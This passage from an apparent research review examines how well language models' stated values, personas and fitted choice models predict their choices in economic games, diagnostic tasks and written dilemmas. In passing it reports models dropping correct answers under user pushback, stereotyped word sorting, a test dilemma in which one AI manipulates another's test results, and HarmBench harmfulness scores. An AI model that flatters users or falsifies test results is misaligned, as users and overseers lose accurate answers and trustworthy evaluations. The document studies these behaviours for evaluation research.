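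The shares may also depend on an arbitrary numbering. The researchers coded the six traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order. Applying those codes to the average answer frequencies they report gives a variance of about 2.37, very close to their total variance of 2.404, so they probably calculated the shares from the codes. If so, a switch from the conscientious option (1) to the honest one (4) counts nine times as much as a switch to the agreeable one (0), and a different order would change the percentages.

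The persona share can be zero even when a persona completely reverses the assistant's preferences. Suppose the assistant gives harmless tasks a utility of 1 and harmful ones −1, and a villain does the opposite. Utilities then average 0 for each persona, and for each kind of task across the two personas, so neither persona nor task alone explains any of the variation. It all comes from the interaction between persona and task, which Yost and colleagues' calculation would put in the remainder. Fitted utilities average zero in every context, so their persona share is always zero.

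At the other end, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, found that personas explained 79% of the variation and the underlying language model 21%. They gave five language models five roles each, among them neutral, Taoist and corporate. The 25 combinations answered open-ended questions and then judged one another's answers for kindness. A program turned the judgments into one score T per combination, and the researchers split its variance by language model m:

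$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid m)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[T\mid m])$$

They attribute the first term to the persona, but it contains everything except the language models' averages, including any interaction between persona and model. If the corporate role makes one model colder and another warmer, that difference counts towards the persona, so 79% is an upper bound on the persona's average effect.

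EigenBench scores are also averages over many questions, which removes most of the variation that dominates the police study. If the variation that persona doesn't explain in Yost and colleagues' answers were independent between scenarios, averaging over 100 scenarios would reduce its variance about a hundredfold. Persona would then explain about 87% of the variance in the averages. The two studies' figures could therefore describe the same behaviour, and neither helps much in predicting single choices.

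*Stable Personas* (2026) reports even higher shares, 92.30% for models' descriptions of themselves and 89.50% for observers' ratings. Its personas differed in how intensely they expressed the characteristic being scored, so the design almost guaranteed a large share.

Detailed personas based on real people can still leave a model poor at predicting how individuals differ. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 could answer survey questions as particular people when given full descriptions of them. The model's average answer to each question correlated at 0.774 with people's average answer. Once the researchers subtracted the human average for each question, the model's answers explained only 4.44% of the differences between individuals. The model did best on ten questions about support for policies. On the others, the researchers could not tell whether the descriptions lacked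 the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

Chang and colleagues also built something close to a factor model of one language model's choices across personas. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer questions as 20 historical figures and then judge the answers for kindness in the same roles. Each persona has loadings as a judge and scores as a writer of answers, and the products of the two go into a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. In the two-factor version, every judge had positive loadings on both factors, so none of them reversed the others' preferences, even though they included Lenin, Nietzsche and Pope Francis. All the judges had the same written criteria for kindness, so they had much less room to disagree than Damien Kross did when he chose tasks for himself.

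The researchers chose the number of factors by the error on held-out comparisons, but those comparisons came from judges already in the fit. With 37 language models as judges, the error kept falling up to about 30 factors. A leave-context-out test would be simple to add for the historical figures. One could fit the factors without any of Lenin's judgments, then estimate his two loadings from a few dozen of them and predict the rest.

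## Choice models carried from one decision task to another

To use preferences estimated in one kind of decision to predict choices in another, a researcher has to describe the options of both tasks in the same terms. A utility fitted to "You receive a pet parrot", for example, does not help predict how a language model will divide ten tokens with a partner. In what economists call the structural approach, researchers model what a chooser might care about and how imperfectly it acts on those concerns, fit both parts of the model to choices in one task, and use the fitted model to predict choices in another.

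A choice model predicts the language model's choices from scores that the researcher reads off the options, such as how many tokens each player gets. The researcher fits only the weights on these scores. These weights correspond to the loadings in a factor model, where the researcher also has to infer each item's scores from the choices.

### Weights on visible attributes

The simplest choice model consists of little more than weights on the options' attributes. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options described by four attributes, each low, medium or high. In one theme the options were drugs, described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The other themes were public policies and software. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every problem involved a trade-off.

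Let d be the number of levels by which option A beats option B on an attribute. The probability that the language model chooses A is then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f)}}$$

where each β_f is the weight on one attribute and β₀ absorbs any bias towards whichever option comes first. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8. If drug A is one level more effective and one level less safe than drug B, the sum is 0.4, and the language model should choose A 60% of the time.

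Freedman and Toni fitted the choice model's weights on 400 problems and tested them on 100 others, asking each problem three times in each of four arrangements. They did this for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. Averaged over language models and themes, the choice model predicted 80.4% of individual answers to the test problems. A rule that weighted every attribute equally predicted 69.2%, and a rule that picked the option with more winning attributes predicted 63.4%.

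The 80.4% is close to the noise ceiling. Any two of the twelve answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time on average, so a predictor that names the same option all twelve times can be right at most about 84% of the time. A more flexible predictor, a lookup table that estimates a separate probability for each combination of attribute differences, reached only 80.6%. There is therefore no sign of large interactions between attributes, though the table would miss some because it falls back on a weighted sum where it has little data.

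This is an easy kind of test, though, because the test problems are mostly new pairings of profiles from the training problems. With four attributes at three levels, only 79 profiles can appear in a trade-off, so each appears in about ten of the training problems. Freedman and Toni also fitted each theme separately. Their three themes have parallel attributes (efficacy in drugs corresponds to effectiveness in policy and capability in software), so they could have used the weights from one theme to predict choices in another, but they did not report such a test.

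Each language model also had to name the attribute that mattered most, in the same line as its choice. The named attribute matched the one with the largest fitted contribution 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were near-ties between the top two fitted contributions. In the quarter of cases where those two were closest, the named and fitted attributes differed 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

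The researchers took 314 test cases where the attribute identified by weights fitted to the model's earlier choices differed from the one the model gave as its reason. They deleted one attribute at a time from the prompt to see which affected the choice more. Deleting the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the stated one changed it in 36.0%. So the fitted weights predicted what would change a decision better than the model's stated reason for that decision did. This result comes from three combinations of model and theme, all without extended reasoning.

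### When the language model has to guess

In those problems the chooser could see the attributes. Many decisions depend on something the chooser doesn't know, so the choice reflects beliefs as well as values. Suppose a language model diagnoses a patient as ill. If it puts the probability of illness at 20%, the choice makes sense only if missing an illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it puts the probability at 40%, missing an illness only has to be 1.5 times as bad.

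Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. They used four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants) and tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The language model could call the patient ill, call the patient healthy, or defer. If p is the stated probability of illness, the expected costs of these actions are

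$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad p\,c_{FN}, \qquad c_{\text{defer}}$$

where the three c's are the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. The choice model gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to minus its expected cost. Yamin and colleagues fitted the three costs to the decisions and interpreted only their ratios.

They then compared these revealed costs with the costs the language models reported when asked. For each set of costs, they computed the best action given the stated probabilities and counted how often the language model had taken it. The revealed costs matched 61.3% to 82.2% of decisions, depending on the model. Costs reported for the task in general matched 24.2% to 58.0%, and costs reported for a specific patient matched 28.0% to 60.4%.

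Revealed costs thus describe behaviour better than stated ones, but the comparison favours them in three ways. Yamin and colleagues describe no held-out cases for it, so the revealed costs seem to have been judged on the decisions used to fit them. With only three costs to fit, this probably adds little to their advantage. More importantly, the language models deferred almost every time in some settings, where always predicting deferral would score as well as any fitted costs. The prompt also asked what the relative costs "should be" in a decision support system, and a language model might recommend one set of costs to a designer and act on another without misdescribing its own behaviour. The advantage also varied, and was small for Llama, where revealed costs matched 61.3% of decisions and case-specific reports matched 60.4%.

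In a stricter test in the same paper, the researchers predicted the language model's decisions under a changed prompt. They added either the cost of each type of error or the probability of illness, estimated from data. For each change, they predicted how much it would reduce the total cost of the decisions, and compared the prediction with the actual reduction.

For the cost prompts, the researchers assumed that a language model would keep its beliefs and adopt the costs it was given. The predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56. For the probability prompts, they assumed that it would adopt the new probability and keep its old costs. The correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted reductions tended to go with smaller actual ones. The language models had changed how they weighed errors against deferring, and deferred less often once the prompt contained a probability, as if deferral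 had become more costly.

When Yamin and colleagues refitted the costs to the decisions made under each new prompt, the correlations rose to 0.91 and 0.75. This shows that the same formula can describe the choices in both contexts with different costs, but it doesn't test prediction in a new context, because the refitted costs use the choices made there. The original fitted values therefore failed a small leave-context-out test on the probability prompt, although only a few lines of the prompt changed and the patients, the options and the question stayed the same.

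### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) test transfer between tasks most directly in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play three economic games, fitted a choice model to each, and used it to predict choices in the other two.

The first part of their Preference-Behavior Model describes values. Let X be the language model's own earnings, Y its partner's earnings and E an environmental outcome, all added up over the game. The utility is

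$$U = \frac{1}{10}\Big\{w_m\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - w_g\,|X-Y| + w_e E\Big\}$$

Here w_m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight on the partner's earnings, w_g is the weight on the gap between the two players' earnings, and w_e is the weight on the environment. A positive w_g means a dislike of inequality, and a negative w_g means a liking for it. The absolute values of the three w's are set to sum to 1, because doubling all three weights and halving the precision (described below) would not change any choice probability.

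Suppose each token a player contributes to a common fund returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. Contributing a token then leaves the player 0.4 tokens worse off and the partner 0.8 better off. If only money matters, the player should contribute everything when a is above one third and nothing when it is below. Each scenario gives only one such threshold, so the researchers needed many scenarios with different returns to estimate a.

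The second part describes how the language model turns values into choices. In each round it picks a number from 0 to 10, and the probability of picking x is

$$P(x) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(x) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(x)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

$$p_r(x) \propto e^{\,\beta q_r(x) + b R(x)}$$

Here q_full is the value of an action when the chooser considers all remaining rounds, and q_one is its value when the chooser considers only the current round. R(x) is 1 if x repeats the previous choice and 0 otherwise. The five parameters work as follows:

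- Precision (β) is how reliably the language model picks actions with higher values. In the example, if a is one half, contributing all ten tokens has a utility 0.2 higher than contributing none. With β at 20, ten tokens is about 55 times as likely as none, but only 1.5 times as likely as nine.
- The discount factor (δ) enters through q_full. It multiplies the value of what happens in the next round, and again for each round after that. At 1 the future counts fully, and at 0 it doesn't count at all.
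- One-step planning (ω) is the probability that the language model ignores later rounds altogether on a given decision. Discounting gives the future less weight in each decision, while this parameter mixes farsighted decisions with shortsighted ones.
- Repetition bias (b) favours the previous choice when positive and switching when negative. At b = 1, the odds of repeating the previous choice are 2.7 times as high as its value alone would suggest.
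- The lapse rate (ε) is the probability of a random choice. It also keeps the log loss finite.

A low contribution could mean that the language model cares little about its partner, plans badly or discounts later benefits. Fitting only its values would attribute every mistake to those values. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate the values together with how the language model plans and chooses. They start by assuming that it plans ahead and chooses well, and depart from that assumption only as far as its choices require.

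### Three games

Each game has one to five rounds, and each player receives ten tokens per round. The partner is a script that follows a fixed rule, such as copying the other player's last move. The prompt discloses the rule, so the language model doesn't have to guess what its partner will do. This removes the problem of unknown beliefs from the diagnostic tasks.

In the Public Goods Game, players contribute to a common fund, as in the example. Contributions can help or harm the environment, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment. In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, if the players' joint contribution falls below a threshold, both risk losing some or all of the tokens they kept. In the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, players take from a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much.

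Helping the partner doesn't always require altruism. In the Collective-Risk Dilemma, suppose each player has 10 tokens, the threshold is 10, the partner gives 4, and falling short means a 90% chance of losing everything. A selfish player should give the missing 6 and keep 4, because giving nothing leaves 1 token on average. If the chance of loss is only 50% and a loss takes half of the tokens, giving nothing leaves 7.5 on average, so a selfish player should give nothing.

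Choices in the shared-resource game can be just as misleading. In one setting, effort earns nothing once the total reaches 12 units. If the partner exerts 4, a selfish player earns most by exerting only 4 of the 10 available units. A researcher could mistake this restraint for concern about the environment. The choice model therefore needs the rules of each game to calculate what a selfish player would do.

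Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios per game, with different stakes, starting wealth and partner rules. They ran 100 of them ten times each and the rest once. Three openly available language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played the games. Each played under 24 personas that described in words how much to care about each outcome, for example only about the environment, or equally about one's own and the partner's earnings. One persona cared about nothing, and a control condition had no persona.

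The researchers fitted the choice model separately to each combination of language model, persona and game. They left no persona out of the fit, so the study tests transfer between tasks for a fixed persona and cannot show whether a new persona's choices could be predicted.

### Predicting new scenarios in the same game

The first test used four-fold cross-validation, which fits the choice model to three quarters of the scenarios, predicts choices in the remaining quarter, and repeats this until each quarter has been predicted once. Repetitions of a scenario and versions that differed only in their environmental stakes were kept in the same quarter, so the choice model was never tested on near-copies of scenarios it had been fitted to.

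Abels and colleagues compared the full choice model with simpler versions on several measures. These included accuracy, log loss and a score that penalizes predictions more the further they are from the actual choice. They present the scores in charts, and the comparisons came out as follows:

| Values | Choice process | Result against the full choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Those the persona prompt describes | Nearly perfect maximization | Generally worse |
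| Those the persona prompt describes | Optimal planning with fitted precision | Worse on every measure in every game |
| Those the persona prompt describes | All five parameters fitted | Worse on every measure in every game, by a smaller margin than the first version |
| Fitted to the choices | Nearly perfect maximization | Worse on most measures |

Both parts of the choice model therefore improve predictions within a game. The third row is the most informative about values because the simpler version there can describe mistakes as flexibly as the full model can. That version still predicts less well, so the language models' departures from their personas' prescribed values were partly systematic.

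These baselines don't show how close the full model comes to the best possible prediction. The 100 scenarios with ten runs each could be used to estimate that limit, the noise ceiling. A lookup table of typical choices would also be a useful baseline, because all four simpler versions share the same utility formula.

### Predicting one game from another

The researchers tested transfer with zero-shot prediction. They took all the parameters fitted in one game, for both values and the choice process, and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. They recalculated only the value of each action, using the new game's rules.

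The baseline was an optimal planner with the values the persona prompt describes. The transferred choice model used only the choices the language model made under that prompt in another game, not the prompt itself. It was at least as accurate as the baseline in most comparisons, including every transfer to the Collective-Risk Dilemma. Accuracy fell modestly when the researchers predicted Qwen's choices in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, and when they used Muse's choices in that game to predict its choices in the Public Goods Game.

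The transferred model had a lower log loss than the baseline in every comparison, but the baseline is easy to beat on this measure because its precision is fixed at 10,000. In the earlier example, if a language model contributes nine tokens where the baseline expects ten, the utility gap of 0.02 becomes a log loss of about 200, while a uniform guess among eleven actions scores 2.4. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the advantage mainly reflects the fixed precision. The transferred model also did better in every comparison on their score for distance from the actual choice, which is a fairer measure.

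The Collective-Risk Dilemma was the best source for predicting choices in the other two games, for all three language models and on every measure. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because contributing has an immediate cost, as in the Public Goods Game, and crossing a threshold can prevent a bad collective outcome, as in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma.

Transfer was weakest from the Common-Pool Resource dilemma to the Public Goods Game. For all three language models, the predicted outcomes (average earnings, inequality and environmental effects) were further from the actual ones than the baseline's were. The fitted weights may explain why. For the persona that cares only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight should be 1, but it was 0.423 in the Common-Pool Resource dilemma, compared with 0.985 in the Collective-Risk Dilemma and 0.879 in the Public Goods Game.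 Weights learned from the Common-Pool Resource dilemma would therefore understate how much this persona does for the environment elsewhere.

### Why fifteen other tests predicted the games less well

Abels and colleagues also gave the language models fifteen tests of the kind that economists and psychologists use to measure people's preferences. In some, the language model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chooses whether to keep tokens or to send them to an environmental charity or use them to retire emission permits. Together, the tests contain 220 menus of options. The researchers fitted the same utility formula to these choices but modeled the choice process with only precision and lapses, because one-shot decisions involve no planning or previous action.

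Without a persona, the tests and the games gave very different values. In the tests, all three language models weighted their own and the recipient's earnings about equally, but in the games they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight. The environmental weights were also much higher in the tests. In the example where a contributed token returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner, the values from the tests predict that the language model will contribute everything, and those from the games predict that it will contribute nothing.

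To see whether this mattered for behaviour, the researchers used the test results to predict choices in the last round of each game. Nothing comes after the last round, so poor planning cannot explain a failed prediction. Every language model earned more for itself in every game than the tests predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the Public Goods Game.

One likely reason is that the games resemble one another more than they resemble the tests. All three games describe a community contribution or a shared community resource, ask for a number from 0 to 10, and have a partner who receives ten tokens a round and makes moves. In many of the tests, the other person receives only what the language model allots. A language model might share with someone who has no other income but compete with a fellow player, and the utility formula can represent that difference only through the size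 of the earnings gap.

The word "environment" also refers to different things in the games and the tests. In the games it is a number of experimental units, which the researchers scaled to the range of possible earnings, while in the tests it is a donation or a retired permit. A language model could reasonably value a token given to a real cause more than a unit that only counts toward a score. Some of the difference in environmental weight may therefore come from the outcomes and not from the type of task, even after both are converted to the same scale.

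Across personas, the weights from the tests still correlated at 0.83 with the values in the persona prompts, compared with 0.87 to 0.92 for the weights from the games. The test weights also closely tracked the game weights for inequality, and for altruism in Gemma and Qwen, but tracked them less closely for money and the environment. For example, personas with no concern for the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.209 in the tests and 0.029 in the games.

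A high correlation across personas is also easier to achieve than accurate predictions for one persona. Some personas want to maximize inequality and others want to eliminate it, so any method that recovers the broad instruction will produce a high correlation. Finer distinctions were harder to recover. In the games, personas with intended money weights of one third and one half had almost the same average estimates, 0.471 and 0.484.

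Abels and colleagues also evaluated the two kinds of transfer differently. They scored transfer between games on 23 personas against an optimal planner, but scored predictions from the tests only on the last rounds of the control condition, by comparing outcomes. A direct comparison would predict the same game choices from another game and from the fifteen tests, using the same personas and measures. It should include the control condition, because in the other conditions the choices reflect an instruction repeated in both prompts, not the language model's default preferences.

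### Do the values or the choice process transfer?

Because Abels and colleagues always transferred the values and the choice process together, their scores don't show which of the two makes the predictions accurate. The lapse rate never changes which action is most probable, and precision rarely does, so gains in accuracy over the baseline probably come from the fitted values, from how the language model plans, or from its tendency to repeat itself. Improvements in log loss could come from precision and the lapse rate alone, since any choice model that allows for mistakes will beat one that rules them out.

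The weights fitted to a language model's choices in one game are clearly somewhat informative about its weights in another. The two sets of weights correlated about as strongly as the values in the persona prompts did, and sometimes more strongly. Where the correlation was stronger, the language model must have departed from its instructions in similar ways in both games. Abels and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for the choice process, so it is unclear whether a language model that discounts the future in one game also does so in another.

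The existing fits would be enough to settle this with four predictions for each new game:

| | Choice process from the source game | Nearly perfect maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the source game | Tested | Not tested |
| Values in the persona prompt | Not tested | Tested (the baseline) |

If the values estimated from the source game predicted choices well with either choice process, the transfer would come from the preferences. If the choice process estimated from that game predicted equally well with the values in the prompt, the fit would mostly have captured how noisily and shortsightedly the language model plays.

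Even this design depends on the fit having separated the two parts correctly, and Abels and colleagues note that joint estimation does not guarantee a unique separation. Suppose a language model contributes little in early rounds of the Public Goods Game with a partner who rewards generosity. A low δ, meaning a strong preference for the present over the future, could explain this, but so could a low weight on the partner's earnings. Only scenarios in which the two explanations predict different choices can distinguish them, such as a single-round game, where there is no future to discount. This is one benefit of including games of different lengths.

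The same problem would be worse if the language model had to guess a partner's behaviour. If it wrongly expected the partner to contribute nothing, it could look selfish, much as a wrong probability of illness can look like a strange attitude to error. Asking for beliefs separately, as Yamin and colleagues did, would help, but they also found that mentioning a probability in the prompt can change the choices.

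Abels and colleagues used one wording per game and one per persona, so nobody knows how much of the transfer would remain if the prompts were paraphrased. Their games also last at most five rounds, with disclosed rules and eleven possible moves. An agent working on an open-ended task has no such list of moves from which a researcher could calculate utilities.

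## Stated values against choices in described situations

A researcher can ask a language model what it values instead of inferring its values from its moves in games. The usual method is to rank the model's values by its answers to a questionnaire, then check whether the ranking predicts its choices in situations described in about a paragraph. The prediction is zero-shot because the ranking is based only on the questionnaire, which is a different kind of item from the described situations.

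### Questionnaires and everyday dilemmas

The PVQ-40, a common questionnaire, contains forty short portraits of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each portrait resembles them. The ratings give scores for ten values, such as security, power and benevolence, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared these scores with choices in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice. They had two language models write an action for each value in each situation, then arranged the actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one post, a parent learns that their three-year-old son will spend a day with the other parent's new partner. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed.

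Ten models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered both sets of questions. Across the ten values, a model's questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.32 with how often it chose the actions written for each value. The average was 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers the researchers kept. With only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, and averaging over the ten models barely narrows it because they made almost identical choices. The data are therefore too imprecise to show whether models are less consistent than people, or whether their questionnaire scores predict their choices at all.

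That similarity between models is a problem for the questionnaire. Any two models' choice frequencies for the ten values correlated at 0.99 or higher, and the models' average correlated with the people's average at 0.99. One could therefore predict a model's value profile almost perfectly from another model's choices, without asking the first model any questions. The answers probably depend mostly on the options, since almost any adviser would propose the meeting. Individual people differed from one another much more than the models did, but part of that difference is sampling noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions.

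Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, replaced the options with replies to real requests. They used 104 queries from chatbot logs and advice columns, each with five possible replies. Earlier researchers had linked these replies to values and personality traits using ratings from 681 people. For eight open models, Song, Choi and colleagues computed the log probability of the model writing each reply and averaged these for each value. A model with a stronger preference for benevolence should assign higher probability to benevolent replies.

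Rankings of a model's values from two versions of the values questionnaire had an average rank correlation of 0.74, but rankings from the longer version and from the replies correlated at only 0.31. For the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits that includes agreeableness and conscientiousness, the corresponding figures were 0.77 and 0.26. Individual models' correlations on the second comparison ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, which is not surprising for rankings of only five traits.

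Song and colleagues also checked whether items meant to measure the same value received similar scores. In the PVQ-40, the value behind each item explained 53% of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 23% when the value labels were shuffled. For the replies, it explained about 4% of the variation in the models' probabilities, the same as with shuffled labels. When people instead rated how closely the same replies matched their own thinking, the value labels explained 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% by chance. The replies therefore carry information about values that doesn't show up in the models' probabilities.

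The researchers argue that models recognize what a questionnaire item measures and answer accordingly. A personality item that mentions "a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness, but a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing is not. Models usually identified the trait or value behind the questionnaire items but were near chance on the replies. The researchers then made the items less obvious, for example by changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49% to 24% for the personality questionnaire. For the values questionnaire it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. Agreement with the replies improved for both. Some of the consistency that looks like a stable disposition therefore probably comes from models recognizing what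 the items measure.

A reply's score depends on more than the values it expresses. Long replies are much less probable than short ones, and some queries have less predictable replies than others. Song and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they divided each score by the reply's length, but they did not compare each score with those of the other four replies to the same query. That comparison would cancel whatever the five scores have in common, as a forced choice does, and might reveal some of the missing structure.

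Personas widened the gap between the models' questionnaire answers and their replies. The researchers gave seven of the models personas, such as an elderly or politically conservative person, and compared the shifts in their values with real differences between groups in a European survey. The shifts in the longer questionnaire mostly pointed the same way as the human differences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The average for the replies was −0.03, so their shifts had almost no relation to the human differences.

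### Asking about the exact behaviour

Broad traits also predict particular actions poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore tried questions about the behaviour itself, based on the theory of planned behaviour. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. For a card game with a risk of loss, a Big Five item would be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the specific item is a statement that the respondent intends to flip cards carefully in this game.

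The researchers tested eleven models on four tasks. One was the card game. In the sycophancy task, other people's opinions put pressure on the model's answer. In the honesty task, the model stated its confidence in an answer and could then revise it. The implicit bias task used word sorting to reveal stereotypes. The researchers ran each model under about 54 settings, which varied the randomness of its replies, the system prompt, and which of two opposite policies the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. For each model, they correlated the questionnaire scores with behaviour across these settings. The task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation in half of the runs and took place in a new conversation in the other half.

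| Task | Questionnaire and behaviour, same conversation | Questionnaire and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks, while the best Big Five trait reached only 0.06 to 0.07. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that the more strongly a model said it would sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this based on research on people who try to suppress their biases. A reliable negative relation is also useful for prediction if the researcher knows the sign in advance.

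The right-hand column suggests why the relation for sycophancy vanished in separate conversations. The questionnaire describes a policy, and a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. Sycophancy with the questionnaire in the conversation and sycophancy without it correlated at −0.96 for Qwen 235B and −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Noise would push these correlations towards zero, not make them strongly negative, so the questionnaire must have changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues call this priming. They contrast it with a common cause, where training shapes both what a model says and what it does, so the relation survives in separate conversations. They see signs of a common cause for honesty and implicit bias.

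When the researchers combined the tasks, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive relation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models 30 different personas made their questionnaire answers more stable between conversations but didn't restore that relation. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

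These correlations don't measure the preference core, the part of a model's preferences that stays the same across contexts. If a model is equally cautious under all 54 settings, its caution can't contribute to a correlation across them, however accurately it describes itself. The experiment shows whether a model's statements follow the shifts in its behaviour between settings, which is closer to predicting a context's loadings than to predicting the core.

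### How the answer format creates or hides a failure

A researcher who ranks a model's values has to decide whether the model may decline to choose, and *Mind the Gap* shows that this decision matters a lot. In the study, 24 models answered the questions about pairs of values and then chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. The researchers ranked 16 values from each set of answers and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. In some runs the models had to pick a side, and in others they could also answer that both were equal or that it depends. The researchers discarded these neutral answers before ranking.

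When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both the value questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its stated values and its choices was about 0.2. When it could answer the value questions neutrally but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7, and it rose for other models too. When models could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation for many of them was near zero or negative.

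Forced choices can create a mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices in dilemmas. Suppose a model firmly puts truthfulness above privacy and care but has no real preference between those two. In the value questions, some feature of the wording makes it name privacy over care, so its stated ranking is truthfulness, privacy, care. In the dilemmas, an equally trivial lean puts care ahead of privacy. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.5, although the model's only real preference is the same in both. Treating privacy and care as tied in the stated ranking raises the correlation to 0.87. The risk was high in this study because the models always gave their most probable answer, so a 51% lean counted as much as certainty.

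Discarding neutral answers from the dilemmas removes some of the choices to be predicted, and for some models nearly all of them, whereas discarding them from the value questions only cleans up the predictor. The few choices that remain make a poor ranking, so a correlation near zero is only weak evidence that the stated values are wrong. But if a model would normally refuse to take sides, the 0.7 describes choices it makes only when required to, and the forced format has hidden a failure. A better test would keep the neutral answers and predict them too, since two values with nearly equal utilities should produce many of them.

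The answer format also affected whether more capable models showed better agreement between statements and choices. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, they did (rank correlation 0.58) only when neutral answers were allowed for the value questions but not for the dilemmas. With forced choices for both, the correlation was −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Forced choices can also recover information that other formats lose. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict their own behaviour on nine existing tests. One test measured how often Llama 3.3 70B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. Asked how often it would do this, the model answered 0% for every subject, so its predictions couldn't rank the subjects. Across all the tests and models, the average correlation between such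 direct estimates and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.22 when the models instead had to choose between two situations. A model can compare two situations without stating a particular rate of bad behaviour.

Rating scales have problems that neither neutral answers nor paired questions address. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items in a sexism questionnaire after they reversed the order of the answer options. Across the 17 models they tested, sexism and racism scores still correlated at 0.47, about as they do in people, but neither predicted bias in the models' writing and recommendations. Two questionnaires can agree because models answer both in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence about the models' other behavior.

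### Dilemmas as the source of the ranking

If a model's stated values predict its choices poorly, a researcher can instead rank its values by its choices in dilemmas and use that ranking to predict something else. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* with LitmusValues, the method that provided the dilemmas and the 16 values for *Mind the Gap*. In one dilemma, an AI system learns that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values that support it. When a model picks an action, the values supporting it count as winning against those supporting the other action, and a rating system like the one used for chess players turns these wins into a ranking.

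The rankings from these choices correlated only weakly with the models' stated values. The rank correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked, but first in their choices. With only 16 values, chance alone produces rank correlations beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty, so both figures are compatible with no relation. Both also come from forced choices, and the experiments that allowed neutral answers suggest that weak preferences explain part of the gap between stated values and choices.

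The dilemma rankings were fairly consistent across domains such as healthcare and education. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 across five domains and 0.55 across five wordings of the abstract question. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63. This suggests that the ranking from four domains would predict the fifth reasonably well, but Chiu and colleagues measured only agreement and did not predict any choices.

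The researchers tested whether the rankings predict harmful behaviour elsewhere. HarmBench measures whether users can get a model to help with things like cybercrime or biological weapons, which the dilemmas don't cover. For 28 models with published HarmBench scores, the researchers correlated the score with the model's rating for each value. Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with the score. Models that put more weight on privacy (0.51), truthfulness (0.43) or respect (0.40) tended to be safer, and those that put more weight on sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) or care (−0.48) tended to be less safe.

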